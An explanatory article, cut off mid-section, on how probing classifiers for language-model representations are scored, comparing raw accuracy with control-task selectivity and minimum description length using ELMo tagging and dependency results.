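# Probe selectivity, control tasks and description length: when the most accurate probe is not the best evidence

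## What does a probe's accuracy tell us, and what does it leave open?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the internal activations of a neural network. A language model turns every word it processes into long lists of numbers. These numbers result from training rather than human design, and looking at them does not reveal what they stand for. Older language software used features that people had chosen, such as word classes and syntax trees, so its builders could at least name its inputs. Researchers use probes to try to recover some of that understanding. If a classifier can predict from the numbers alone whether a word is a noun or a verb, the numbers seem to contain information about nouns and verbs.

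*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's critical review of the method, traces it to 2015 work on static word vectors, followed within a couple of years by studies of translation networks, sentence vectors and image models. A probing experiment takes little compute and returns a single number, the probe's accuracy. Part of that accuracy comes from the network under study and part from what the probe learned from its own training labels, and the number does not separate the two. From 2019 on, researchers proposed scores that account for the probe's contribution. Selectivity subtracts the probe's accuracy on a task with random labels from its accuracy on the real task. Description length counts the bits needed to transmit the labels, including the bits needed for the probe itself. Under either score, a less accurate probe can be better evidence than the most accurate one.

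### How a probing experiment runs

The experimenter freezes the weights of a trained network and runs text through it that people have already labelled by hand. At a chosen layer, the network produces a vector of activations for each word, called the word's *representation* at that layer. The experimenter trains the probe on these representations, each paired with the human label for its word, then tests it on new sentences and reports the percentage of labels it gets right.

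In Belinkov's notation, the network $f$ represents an input $x$ at layer $l$ as $f_l(x)$, and the probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$. The network does not receive $z$ during training, and the probe receives only the vectors, not the text. A probe's accuracy, such as 97 at layer 1, depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe and the probe's dataset.

The hunch behind a probing experiment is usually broader than what the experiment tests. Hewitt's 2019 blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* describes the hunch roughly as the idea that the network developed a notion of property Y by itself and encodes it in order to do its own task better. Nobody can test that directly, so probing tests a substitute claim that the representation has features that predict Y, that a specific family of functions can extract after a specific kind of training on a specific dataset,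 and that hold up on unseen examples and beat a baseline representation. Each part of this claim is testable, but none addresses whether the network encodes Y in order to do its own task better.

### ELMo and two tasks

The 2019 experiments that introduced selectivity used ELMo, a language model from *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018). ELMo combines a model that reads left to right and predicts the next word with one that reads right to left and predicts the previous word. Both are LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time while keeping a running state. Peters and colleagues trained them on about 30 million sentences. ELMo and BERT, the transformer network that soon displaced it, are outdated by current standards, but the debate over how to score probes developed around these two models.

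ELMo supplies three representations for each word. Layer 0 depends only on the word's spelling, so every occurrence of "play" gets the same vector. Layers 1 and 2 each join the outputs of the two LSTMs, 512 numbers from each direction, and these vary with the sentence. When Peters and colleagues took a "play" from a baseball report and looked for the most similar vector elsewhere, they found another "play" from sport. For a "play" on Broadway, they found another sentence about actors. Linguists call an entry in the vocabulary a word *type* and each occurrence of it in text a *token*. Layer 0 therefore has one vector per type, while layers 1 and 2 have one per token.

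Part-of-speech tagging, the most common probing task, assigns each token a grammatical category. The standard English data come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles with 45 tags, including separate ones for singular nouns, plural nouns and past-tense verbs. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2019) shows that "back" can take six different tags depending on context, including adjective in "a back seat", noun in "in the back" and verb in "back the bill". Yet 86% of the word types in the *Journal* corpus only ever occur with one tag. The rest are common words that make up 55% of running text, but even these usually occur with one particular tag. A program that ignores context and gives every word its most frequent tag is therefore right 92.34% of the time, while the best taggers reach about 97%. Most of the interesting variation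 in tagging scores falls within this gap of less than five points.

The other task is dependency edge prediction, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) derived from grammatical parsing in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For each word, the probe must find its grammatical parent, the word it depends on. In "The cook burned the toast", "burned" is the parent of both "cook" and "toast", and the parent of each "the" is its noun. "Burned" is the root of the sentence and has no parent, so Hewitt and Liang don't score it. They also score each link separately and do not require the predicted links to form a tree. The answer is a position in the sentence, and the same word can have its parent at different positions in different sentences, so knowing the word helps predict the answer much less than it does in tagging.

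### Linear, bilinear and MLP probes

Write $h_i$ for the representation of the $i$-th token. A *linear probe* for tagging computes

$$\hat{y}_i = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_i + b).$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ contains the weights for one tag. The tag's score is the weighted sum of the activations plus a constant from $b$. The softmax function turns the 45 scores into probabilities, and the probe predicts the tag with the highest probability. Because the probe uses the activations only through weighted sums, it cannot represent some rules, such as "this tag if exactly one of these two features is present".

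An *MLP probe* (for multi-layer perceptron) puts one or more hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer, Hewitt and Liang's MLP-1, the formula is

$$\hat{y}_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h_i)),$$

where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. That small kink is what lets the probe combine features in ways a weighted sum cannot. MLP-2 repeats the step with a further matrix.

To predict dependency edges, the probe scores pairs of words. A *bilinear probe* gives each candidate parent $j$ of word $i$ the score $h_j^\top A h_i + b$, then takes a softmax over all positions in the sentence. The MLP version concatenates the two vectors and passes them through the hidden layer, giving the score $W_2\, g(W_1 [h_j; h_i])$.

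On ELMo's vectors of 1,024 numbers, a linear tagging probe has about 46,000 weights, while an MLP-1 with 1,000 hidden units, the default in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, has more than a million. The MLPs are much more *expressive* than the linear probe, meaning they can fit many more different labellings of the same representations.

On ELMo's layer 1, Hewitt and Liang found that larger probes barely improved tagging accuracy (97.2% for the linear probe, 97.3% for both MLPs) but did better on dependency edges, where accuracy rose from 89.0% for the bilinear probe to 92.3% for MLP-1 and 93.9% for MLP-2. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the vectors encode syntactic information in a form no bilinear function can extract, or whether the larger probes learned more of the grammar themselves from the tens of thousands of parsed sentences in their training set.

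### Tagging by lookup

Part-of-speech tagging is especially easy for a probe to get right without grammatical information from the network. Suppose a layer's representation of "hesitantly" identifies the word but contains nothing about grammar, and the word is always an adverb in the treebank. During training, the probe learns to map this representation to "adverb". When it is then tested on "Janet answered hesitantly", it outputs the correct label, although the network supplied only the word's identity.

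Held-out text does not guard against this, because most of its words appear in the training data. Lookup can also go beyond single words. If the vector for "back" identifies the word before it, an expressive probe can learn that "back" is usually a noun after "the" and a verb after "to". These patterns begin to look like grammar, but the probe learned them from the labels.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) gave each word type a fixed vector of random numbers and trained an MLP probe to tag words from those vectors. The vectors were untrained, so they could not contain any grammar. The probe still scored about 90%, almost the same as the most-frequent-tag rule on the same data (89.9%). The rule's score is lower here than in the textbook, probably because Zhang and Bowman kept only 50,000 words and merged the rest into one unknown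 word. Word vectors from trained networks did no better than the random ones, so a 90% tagging score at the word-vector layer is no evidence that the network has learned grammar.

When Zhang and Bowman trained probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences, the accuracy of the probe on random vectors fell to about 79%, while the probe on word vectors from their best language model stayed near 90%. A lookup table only works for words in its training data, and so few sentences contained too few words. The trained vectors presumably place similar words near each other, so a probe can generalise to words outside its training data. Accuracy did not show this difference when the probes were trained on all the labels.

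Memorising doesn't explain all of a probe's accuracy. Looking up single words reaches only around 92%, while probes on ELMo's upper layers reach 97%, so those vectors must carry some information about context. Zhang and Bowman tested whether this information was just the identity of neighbouring words. They trained probes to name the words nearby and found that untrained LSTMs were better for this than any trained one, although the trained networks were better for tagging. Recall of neighbours therefore cannot explain the trained networks' advantage. These results don't show how much of a particular probe's score comes from lookup. Hewitt and Liang built their control tasks, in which every word type gets a random label, to measure that.

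Hewitt's post gives a small example of how a probe's accuracy can mislead. A language has three parts of speech, but a network sorts its words into only two classes, so it doesn't distinguish two of the three. A probe that also has access to each word's identity will learn to tell those two apart. This raises its accuracy, but the experimenter no longer finds out that the network lacks the distinction.

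### Three things "encodes" can mean

Researchers usually report a successful probe by saying that the representation "encodes" the property. Belinkov complains that they often use related words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them precisely. These words can refer to at least three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the property is *recoverable*: some function, given enough training data, can get it from the representation. This is easy to satisfy. Hewitt's post gives the example of a camera, which has not learned to recognise objects just because a classifier can be trained to recognise them in its images. If a representation preserves the whole sentence, anything that one could work out from the sentence can also be worked out from the representation. A later section discusses an argument that, if correct, makes this true of such networks quite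 generally.

A stronger claim is that the property is *easy to extract*, meaning that a simple probe or a few labels are enough. Ease is a matter of degree, so the claim is meaningful only if the limits on the probe and its data are stated. Peters and colleagues had this sort of claim in mind when they used a linear classifier to tag words from ELMo's representations. They called the result a direct test of the representations because such a classifier adds little capacity. The camera doesn't meet this standard, because getting from raw pixels to object names takes a powerful classifier.

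A probe's high accuracy establishes a correlation between vectors and labels, but it leaves open whether the network *uses* the property, meaning that its output would change if the property were missing or different. Belinkov points out that the probe is trained after the network, and that the experiment no longer takes into account the task the network was trained on. ELMo, for example, has a connection that adds the output of layer 1 to layer 2, so a feature of layer 1 could appear in layer 2 whether or not the model's predictions depend on it.

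A property that the network uses must be recoverable, but it need not be easy to extract with a linear probe, since the network's later layers are not linear. Nor does easy extraction show that the network uses the property, although Belinkov notes that some early work took a linear probe to reveal the features the network relies on. A low score may mean that the property is absent, or only that this probe could not extract it with this much data.

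A probe's accuracy is evidence that a property can be recovered from a representation. If the probe is restricted, its accuracy is also some evidence that the property is easy to extract, though the probe may instead have memorized labels and looked them up. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model uses the property. Later sections examine how far selectivity and description length improve the evidence for each of these three claims.

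### Two kinds of ranking reversal

A *ranking reversal* happens when two candidates change places because the score changed, while the property stayed the same. Peters and colleagues found that ELMo's layer 1 beat layer 2 at tagging (97.3% against 96.8%) but lost to it at telling apart the senses of ambiguous words (67.4 against 69.0 on F1, which combines precision and recall). This is not a ranking reversal, because the layers changed places when the property changed.

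The ranking of two probes on the same representation can reverse when the score changes. On layer 1 of ELMo, the MLP beats the linear probe at tagging by a tenth of a point in accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang found that the linear probe is far ahead once the score takes the capacity to memorise into account. This changes which probe an experimenter should trust to examine ELMo.

Accuracy and selectivity can rank layers or models differently even when the kind of probe is fixed, and this affects what we conclude about the network itself. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tags parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), the same order that Peters and colleagues had reported, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Which layer best encodes parts of speech therefore depends on the measure, and choosing a measure requires deciding what "encodes" means.

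## How does selectivity score a probe, and which probes does it favour?

Hewitt and Liang measure how well a probe can memorise by training the same kind of probe again on the same representations, but with random labels instead of grammatical ones. The probe can only predict these labels by memorising the label for each word.

### Random tags for words

To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, the experimenter goes through the vocabulary and draws one of the 45 tags at random for each word type $v$. This draw, $C(v)$, is the type's control label. The experimenter then relabels the whole treebank, training and test sentences alike, giving every token the label of its type:

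$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \big(C(x_1),\dots,C(x_T)\big).$$

Hewitt and Liang call the two features of this design *structure* and *randomness*. Structure means a word has the same label everywhere, so a probe can learn the label from some sentences and apply it in others. Randomness means the experimenter draws each word's label independently, so no network can have learned these labels during its own training, and knowing the label of "cat" doesn't help a probe guess the label of "dog".

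Hewitt and Liang draw from the 45 tags in proportion to their frequency in running text, so that each label is about as common in the control task as in the real one. They add that the exact distribution isn't crucial. If the draw were uniform, rare tags would turn up as often as nouns, and always guessing the most common tag would be less accurate than in the real task.

A control task gives a word the same label in every context, so "back", which can take six part-of-speech tags in English, gets only one control label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that this can make the control task rather trivial and unlike natural language (discussed in a later section).

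### Random attachments for dependency edges

For dependency edges, the control label can't be a random position in the sentence, such as 12, because many sentences have fewer than 12 tokens. Hewitt and Liang instead pick one of three rules for each word type, with equal probability. Every token of that type then attaches to itself, to the first token of the sentence or to the last one, depending on the rule.

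Their example is "The Ways and Means Committee will hold a hearing on the bill next Tuesday." In the real parse, the parent of "hearing" is "hold". In the control task, "hearing" attaches to the final full stop, "on" attaches to itself, and "a" attaches to the first word. "The" and "the" follow different rules because the capital letter makes them different word types. Six of the fifteen tokens, including the full stop, attach to the full stop. These attachments look nothing like a syntax tree, but neither task requires a tree, so both have the same possible answers.

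### The ceiling on control accuracy

A probe can't learn the random label of a word that never occurs in its training data. Control accuracy is therefore at most the share of test tokens whose type occurs in training, plus the share guessed correctly by chance among the rest.

Two five-token sentences from Hewitt and Liang are enough to work this out by hand. Suppose that a probe trains only on "The cat ran quickly ." with the control labels 10, 37, 10, 15 and 3, and that the experimenter then tests it on "The dog ran after !":

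| Test token | The | dog | ran | after | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | past-tense verb | preposition | end of sentence |
| Control label | 10 | 15 | 10 | 42 | 42 |
| Type seen in training? | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The probe can have memorised the labels of "The" and "ran", which are two of the five tokens, or 40%. It can only guess the other three. If its best guess is right one time in seven, it gets another 3/7 of a token right on average, so its highest expected accuracy is about 2.43 out of 5, or 49%.

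The real task has no such ceiling. If the network gives "dog" a vector close to that of "cat", a probe that learned to tag "cat" as a noun will probably tag "dog" as a noun too. Likewise, it may give the exclamation mark the tag it learned for the full stop. Suppose the probe tags everything correctly except "after", for a real accuracy of 80%. If it has also memorised both known words in the control task and gets the rest wrong, its selectivity is 80 − 40 = 40 points. A weaker probe with the same real accuracy that has memorised only "The" has a selectivity of 80 − 20 = 60 points. When two probes are equally accurate on the real task, selectivity therefore favours the one that memorises less.

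The ceiling is much higher on the full treebank. One of Hewitt and Liang's probes reached 94.1% on the tagging control task, so nearly all the test tokens must be words that also occur in the training sentences.

### The formula

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

The two accuracies come from two separately trained probes with the same design, training settings and representations. Selectivity therefore describes a kind of probe applied to a representation, not an individual trained probe. Hewitt's post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* defines it for a "probe family".

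To do well on the control task, a probe has to identify the word from its vector and store a label for it. The probe does the storing, but the representation supplies the word's identity. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the network, even though the network can't have learned the random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that extracts a property from a model by prompting it scored 74.48% on random tags. That would have made it the least selective method tested, but other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questioned the assumption that control accuracy is attributable to the probe alone.

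### Results on ELMo's first layer

Hewitt and Liang used a version of ELMo trained on 5.5 billion words. They trained their probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank and report accuracy on its development set, a held-out part that researchers use for choosing settings. The default probes have no regularisation, so nothing in training limits the size or number of their weights. Figures are percentages or differences between percentages, and some are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

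| Default settings | Linear (tagging) or bilinear (edges) | MLP-1 | MLP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, real labels | 97.2 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Tagging, random labels | 71.2 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Tagging, selectivity | 26.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Edges, real labels | 89.0 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| Edges, random labels | 82.4 | 93.0 | 92.0 |
| Edges, selectivity | 6.6 | −0.7 | 1.9 |

In tagging, the probes are about equally accurate, but the linear probe's selectivity is more than 20 points higher than the MLPs', because the MLPs learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones.

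A linear probe memorises much worse than an MLP partly because of the shape of the regions it can draw. It gives each vector the tag with the highest weighted sum, so the vectors that get a particular tag always form a convex region, with no holes, dents or separate parts. If nouns lie near each other, one convex region can hold most of them. Words that share a random label are scattered all over the space, and an MLP can fit them with an irregular region, but a linear probe can't. The linear probe still got 71.2% of the random tags right, probably by fitting the most frequent words, which make up much of any text.

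For dependency edges, MLP-2 is the most accurate probe, followed by MLP-1 and then the bilinear probe. The bilinear probe is the most selective, followed by MLP-2 and then MLP-1, so the extra MLP layer did not reduce selectivity here.

MLP-1's selectivity of −0.7 means that it learned the random attachments slightly better than the real ones. This doesn't show that ELMo's first layer lacks syntax, since MLP-1 found the right parent for 92.3% of words. Recognising the word helps a probe much more in the control task, where it leaves only three rules to choose from, than in the real task. For the same reason, a selectivity of 6.6 on edges can't be compared directly with one of 26.0 on tags.

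Hewitt and Liang's text and table disagree about the selectivity of unregularised probes. The text gives 16.7 for the bilinear probe and 1.3 for MLP-2. In the table, those numbers belong to probes trained with dropout, a form of regularisation, and the unregularised probes have 6.6 and 1.9. The table is very likely right, because they got 6.7 when they trained a default bilinear probe on the same layer for another experiment. The bilinear probe comes first either way, but by the table's figures its lead over MLP-2 is 4.7 points rather than 15.4.

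### Making an MLP more selective

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to limit an MLP probe's capacity to memorise, and checked whether each lowered accuracy on the control task without hurting accuracy on the real task.

The most effective way to make the MLP more selective for tagging was to shrink its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which cut it from more than a million weights to about 11,000. Tagging accuracy fell by only a tenth of a point, while selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. For dependency edges, hidden layers of 50 units worked well. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, are far larger than they need to be.

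They limited the linear probe in a similar way, by splitting its matrix $A$ into a product $LR$ that passes through only 10 numbers. This restricted linear probe has almost exactly as many weights as the 10-unit MLP-1. The only substantial difference is that the MLP replaces negative numbers with zero at the halfway point. Even so, the MLP got 80.6% on the control task and the linear probe 64.0%, while their accuracies on real tags were 97.2% and 97.0%. The number of weights is evidently a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. (The paper's text gives the MLPs 45 units, against 10 in the table's caption. If 45 is right, the fair comparison is the full linear probe, which has a similar number of weights and scored 71.2%.)

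Training on less data also raised selectivity for tagging. Hewitt and Liang cut the training set to 4,000 and then to 400 sentences, reasoning that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a list. But some of the gain must come from a lower ceiling on control accuracy. A set of 400 sentences contains far fewer word types, so control accuracy drops even if the probe has the capacity to memorise more. For dependency edges, cutting the data badly hurt accuracy on the real task.

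Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, worked especially well for dependency edges. But only some penalty strengths gave both high accuracy and high selectivity, and nothing indicated in advance which ones. Stopping training early made little difference to tagging but helped the MLPs on edges.

Dropout was the most popular way to regularise probes when Hewitt and Liang wrote their paper. It sets a random subset of the activations to zero at each training step, so that a probe can't rely too much on any one of them. The next table gives accuracy and then selectivity for the default probes, for probes with 40% dropout, and for settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand with selectivity in mind.

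| Probe | Default | 40% dropout | Hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 33.0 |
| Tagging, MLP-1 | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 16.6 |
| Tagging, MLP-2 | 97.3 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 15.4 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 7.9 |
| Edges, MLP-1 | 92.3 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 6.2 |
| Edges, MLP-2 | 93.9 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 3.0 |

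With dropout, the tagging MLPs became slightly more accurate but slightly less selective, because they improved more on the random tags than on the real ones. A plausible reason is that dropout is meant to help a model generalise from training examples to new ones, and most new examples in the control task are words the probe saw in training. A probe that generalises better from one "ran" to the next will also do better on random tags. Regularisation that closes the gap between training and test accuracy therefore does not prevent a probe from memorising a tag for each word.

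Dropout did help the linear and bilinear probes. On edges, the bilinear probe with dropout is by far the most selective in the table. Its selectivity is 16.7, compared with 7.9 for the hand-picked bilinear probe, and it is 0.6 points less accurate. Hewitt and Liang write that choosing the right probe gave considerably higher selectivity than dropout in all cases, but their bilinear results contradict this.

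Even the hand-picked MLPs were less selective than the linear and bilinear probes. On dependency edge prediction, restricting MLP-1 also lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%, below the bilinear probe's 91.0%. MLP-2 was still more accurate than both, at 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that ELMo contains some information about syntax trees that a bilinear function can't extract, and they accept that an MLP may sometimes be the better choice for that reason.

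Searching for good probe settings takes work. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used Hewitt and Liang's default MLP-2 probe, which has low selectivity, to show that their own score, covered in the next section, doesn't need such tuning.

### Which words each probe gets wrong

Two probes with nearly the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes on tagging with default settings and examined their pooled errors by hand.

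The MLP's largest advantage was in telling adjectives from nouns inside noun phrases. For example, the treebank labels "rental" in "rental equipment" as an adjective. The MLP got this right, but the linear probe labelled it a noun. The distinction is subtle, since "rental" could pass for either here.

The linear probe was much better than the MLP at tagging singular proper nouns (NNP). The MLP often tagged those ending in "-s" as plural proper nouns (NNPS), including "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co." and the company name "Dataproducts". Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detects signs of plurality and of being a proper noun separately, then combines them into the wrong tag. If so, the MLP's output reflects a combination that the probe made and that ELMo itself may not make.

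This is a hypothesis that they didn't test. It is also incomplete, because a linear probe can add up evidence for "plural" and "proper noun" too, so the difference would have to lie in how finely the MLP can combine them. The errors also don't all count against the expressive probe. Its better performance on "rental" may mean that it extracted a distinction that ELMo really encodes, or that it learned the annotators' habits from the training labels, and we can't tell which from an error count.

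### What decides the ranking when accuracies tie

Let $R$ be a probe's accuracy on the real task and $C$ its accuracy on the control task. The difference in selectivity between two probes $A$ and $B$ is

$$S_A - S_B = (R_A - R_B) - (C_A - C_B).$$

For the default linear probe and MLP-1 on tagging, this gives

$$(97.2 - 97.3) - (71.2 - 92.8) = -0.1 + 21.6 = 21.5.$$

Almost all of the difference comes from the random labels. The same holds for all nine tagging probes in the last table. Their accuracies on real tags range from 97.0% to 97.5%, while their control accuracies range from 64.0% to 94.1%. Ranking the nine by selectivity gives the same order as ranking them by control accuracy alone, from lowest to highest.

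On dependency edges, accuracy on the real task has some effect on which probe is more selective. The bilinear probe is 4.9 points less accurate than MLP-2 on real edges but 9.6 points less accurate on the control task's random attachments, so its selectivity is 4.7 points higher. That lead would disappear if MLP-2 were about five points more accurate on real edges.

For tagging, the reversal is a finding about probes. All nine use the same ELMo vectors, and the control labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a difference in control accuracy doesn't measure how well ELMo represents parts of speech. It indicates which probe would have had more trouble reaching 97% by lookup, and so which probe's result is more informative. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials, and selectivity gives a rough idea of a probe's skill.

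Selectivity doesn't split a probe's accuracy into a part that the probe memorised and a part that came from the network. If it did, ELMo would have contributed 26.0 points to the linear probe's tagging and 4.5 points to the MLP's, although both probes used identical vectors. An MLP that scores 92.8% on random tags can't have a selectivity above 7.2, even if it tags every word correctly. Its ability to memorise random tags also doesn't show that it memorised the real ones, since it may have used the same regularities as the linear probe.

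The linear probe's result is evidence about ELMo because the same limited probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags correctly but only 71.2% of the random ones. Real tags must therefore be much easier to extract from these vectors than an arbitrary sorting of the vocabulary, which means that the vectors group words in a way that matches parts of speech. The result is little evidence of whether the vectors use context, because vectors that grouped words by their most common tag and ignored the sentence could also produce high selectivity.

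Researchers often make stronger claims for selectivity. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which assigns random tags to word types in a tagging dataset, says that selectivity isolates what the model's linguistic knowledge contributes to probe performance. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that a probe with high selectivity succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. The review's claim is defensible if "encodes" means that a simple probe can easily extract the property. The claim that selectivity isolates the model's contribution is inconsistent with the two ELMo numbers.

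### The same comparison on newer models

The higher selectivity of linear probes may be specific to ELMo. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) examined 25 transformer models in six languages, from BERT to versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with seven or eight billion parameters. At every layer, the study trained a linear probe and an MLP with 64 hidden units to predict a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its lexeme, the dictionary word that "walk" and "walked" share. Its control task, like Hewitt and Liang's, gives each word form one random label.

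In most models and layers the linear probe was at least as selective as the MLP. For lexemes the MLP was usually slightly more accurate but less selective, the same reversal as with ELMo, here with a much smaller MLP. In Turkish, however, the MLP was more selective in several model families, especially for lexemes, so selectivity doesn't automatically favour simple probes. Li and Subramani interpret the MLP's lower selectivity elsewhere as a sign that its extra capacity picks up spurious correlations, but lower selectivity shows only that the extra capacity helped more with random labels than with real ones.

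Their lexeme results also show how much selectivity depends on the task. Probes predicted the lexeme with high accuracy in early layers, but selectivity stayed close to zero at all depths, compared with about 40 to 60 percentage points for inflection. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations account for most of the lexeme accuracy. But nearly every word form belongs to a single lexeme, so the real task is close to a lookup table, and the control task, which is also a lookup table, will be about as hard. Almost any representation should therefore give low selectivity here. Li and Subramani note that lexemes have many more possible labels than inflections, and that this difference in difficulty could explain part of the gap.

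Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes on two Pythia language models, with 410 million and one billion parameters, at 19 points during each model's training. Control accuracy hardly changed as the models trained. For parts of speech and several other properties, the selectivity curve was therefore nearly the accuracy curve shifted down by a constant. In their main analysis, they tested whether a signal in the model's training gradients appears before a property becomes easy to decode. Using raw scores instead of selectivity changed the result for only one of 12 properties in each model.

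Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity throughout training for two properties, a word's distance from its grammatical parent and its depth in the syntax tree. They explain that both properties depend more on the sentence than on the word, whereas the control labels depend only on the word, which a linear probe can easily identify. The same mismatch gave MLP-1 its selectivity of −0.7 on ELMo. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training, so a change in selectivity can be informative even when its sign is not.

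In other tasks the ceiling raised selectivity instead. For statistics about word sequences, such as how likely one word is to follow another, Wang and colleagues measured probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the correct values that the predictions account for. It is negative when the predictions are worse than always giving the average. Because they had split the data so that no sequence occurred in both training and test sets, the control probe had nothing it could look up. Its $R^2$ was negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. The same question of what the probe could have looked up applies to designs that attach the random label to something other than a word or word sequence, such as the position in a chain of reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). A later section examines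 these designs.

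## How does description length score a probe, and does it also favour simple ones?

To compute selectivity, an experimenter must create a second task and train a second probe on it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov propose a score that needs only the real labels. They count the bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. The count covers the probe as well as the labels, so if a probe gets its accuracy from a long list of memorised words, that list adds to the total.

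### Alice, Bob and the price of a label

Alice and Bob both have the representations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. She wants to send Bob the labels without errors, in as few bits as possible. Voita and Titov calculate how long her message would be without building anything to send it.

If the representations don't help predict the labels, Alice has to send every label in full. With $K$ possible labels, this takes $\log_2 K$ bits per label, or $n \log_2 K$ bits for all $n$ labels, which is the length of the *uniform code*. With 45 part-of-speech tags, each label takes about 5.49 bits. Voita and Titov trained their probes on treebank sentences containing 950,028 tokens, so the uniform code for their tags is about 5,200 kilobits (thousands of bits).

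If the representations do help, Alice can use a probe to shorten the message. Suppose for now that Bob has a copy of her trained probe. For each representation, the probe gives both of them the same probability for every label, and they can reserve the shortest codewords for the likeliest labels. Say the probe gives a word a probability of 1/2 for noun, 1/4 for verb and 1/4 for adverb. Alice can send "0" for noun, "10" for verb and "11" for adverb. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a label with probability $p$ costs $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Over the whole dataset this adds up to

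$$L_p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Real probabilities are rarely neat powers of two, but by coding the whole sequence together Alice loses at most one bit overall.

This sum is the cross-entropy loss, which training an ordinary probe already minimises. Most software uses natural logarithms, so dividing the loss by 0.693 converts it to bits.

The number of bits needed to encode the labels contains more information than accuracy does. Two probes that label every token correctly have the same accuracy, but one that gives each correct label a probability of 0.6 needs 0.74 bits per label, while one that gives it 0.99 needs about 0.015. A confident mistake takes many more bits, 6.6 if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.01.

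So far, the message length has not included the probe. If the probe didn't count, Alice could pick one that had memorised every label in the dataset and send Bob almost nothing. But Bob doesn't have her trained probe, so the total must include the bits he needs to get it. Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways.

### The variational code: paying for each weight

The direct way is for Alice to send the probe's weights $\theta^*$ first and then the labels:

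$$L^{\text{2-part}} = L_{\text{param}}(\theta^*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_{\theta^*}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

If she writes out every weight to the same precision, the message becomes far too long. Hewitt and Liang's default MLP-2 has about two million weights. At 16 bits each, they would take some 33,000 kilobits, six times as much as sending all the tags with no probe.

But most weights don't need that much precision. In the variational code, Alice and Bob first agree on a *prior* $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the values that weights are likely to have. Training then produces a second distribution $\beta$, which gives a range for each weight instead of a single value. The total codelength is

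$$L^{\text{var}}_{\beta} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[L_{p_\theta}(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n})\big].$$

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the weights from the prior, and gives the number of bits needed to describe the probe. The second term is the data codelength described earlier, averaged over weights drawn from $\beta$.

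Alice uses more bits for a weight when the labels require a more precise value. Suppose the prior $\alpha$ for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the probe works equally well wherever the weight falls in that distribution, $\beta$ can stay equal to $\alpha$ and the weight adds no bits. If the probe needs a value near 1, so that $\beta$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight adds 3.3 bits. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits.

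The formal justification is the *bits-back argument*, which Hinton and van Camp introduced in 1993. Alice draws each weight at random from $\beta$, and she can encode other information in her random choices for Bob to recover later. The formula therefore subtracts those bits from the codelength. With its sign reversed, the formula is the evidence lower bound, the standard objective of variational inference, so any variational method can produce a codelength.

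Voita and Titov replaced the layers of the probe with layers from a network-compression method by Louizos and colleagues. Under its prior, weights close to zero take few bits to encode. As training shortens the total code, whole units of the hidden layers become useless and are removed, so the experimenter gets a smaller probe as well as a codelength. A different prior would give a different codelength, a problem discussed in a later section.

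### The online code: paying for slow learning

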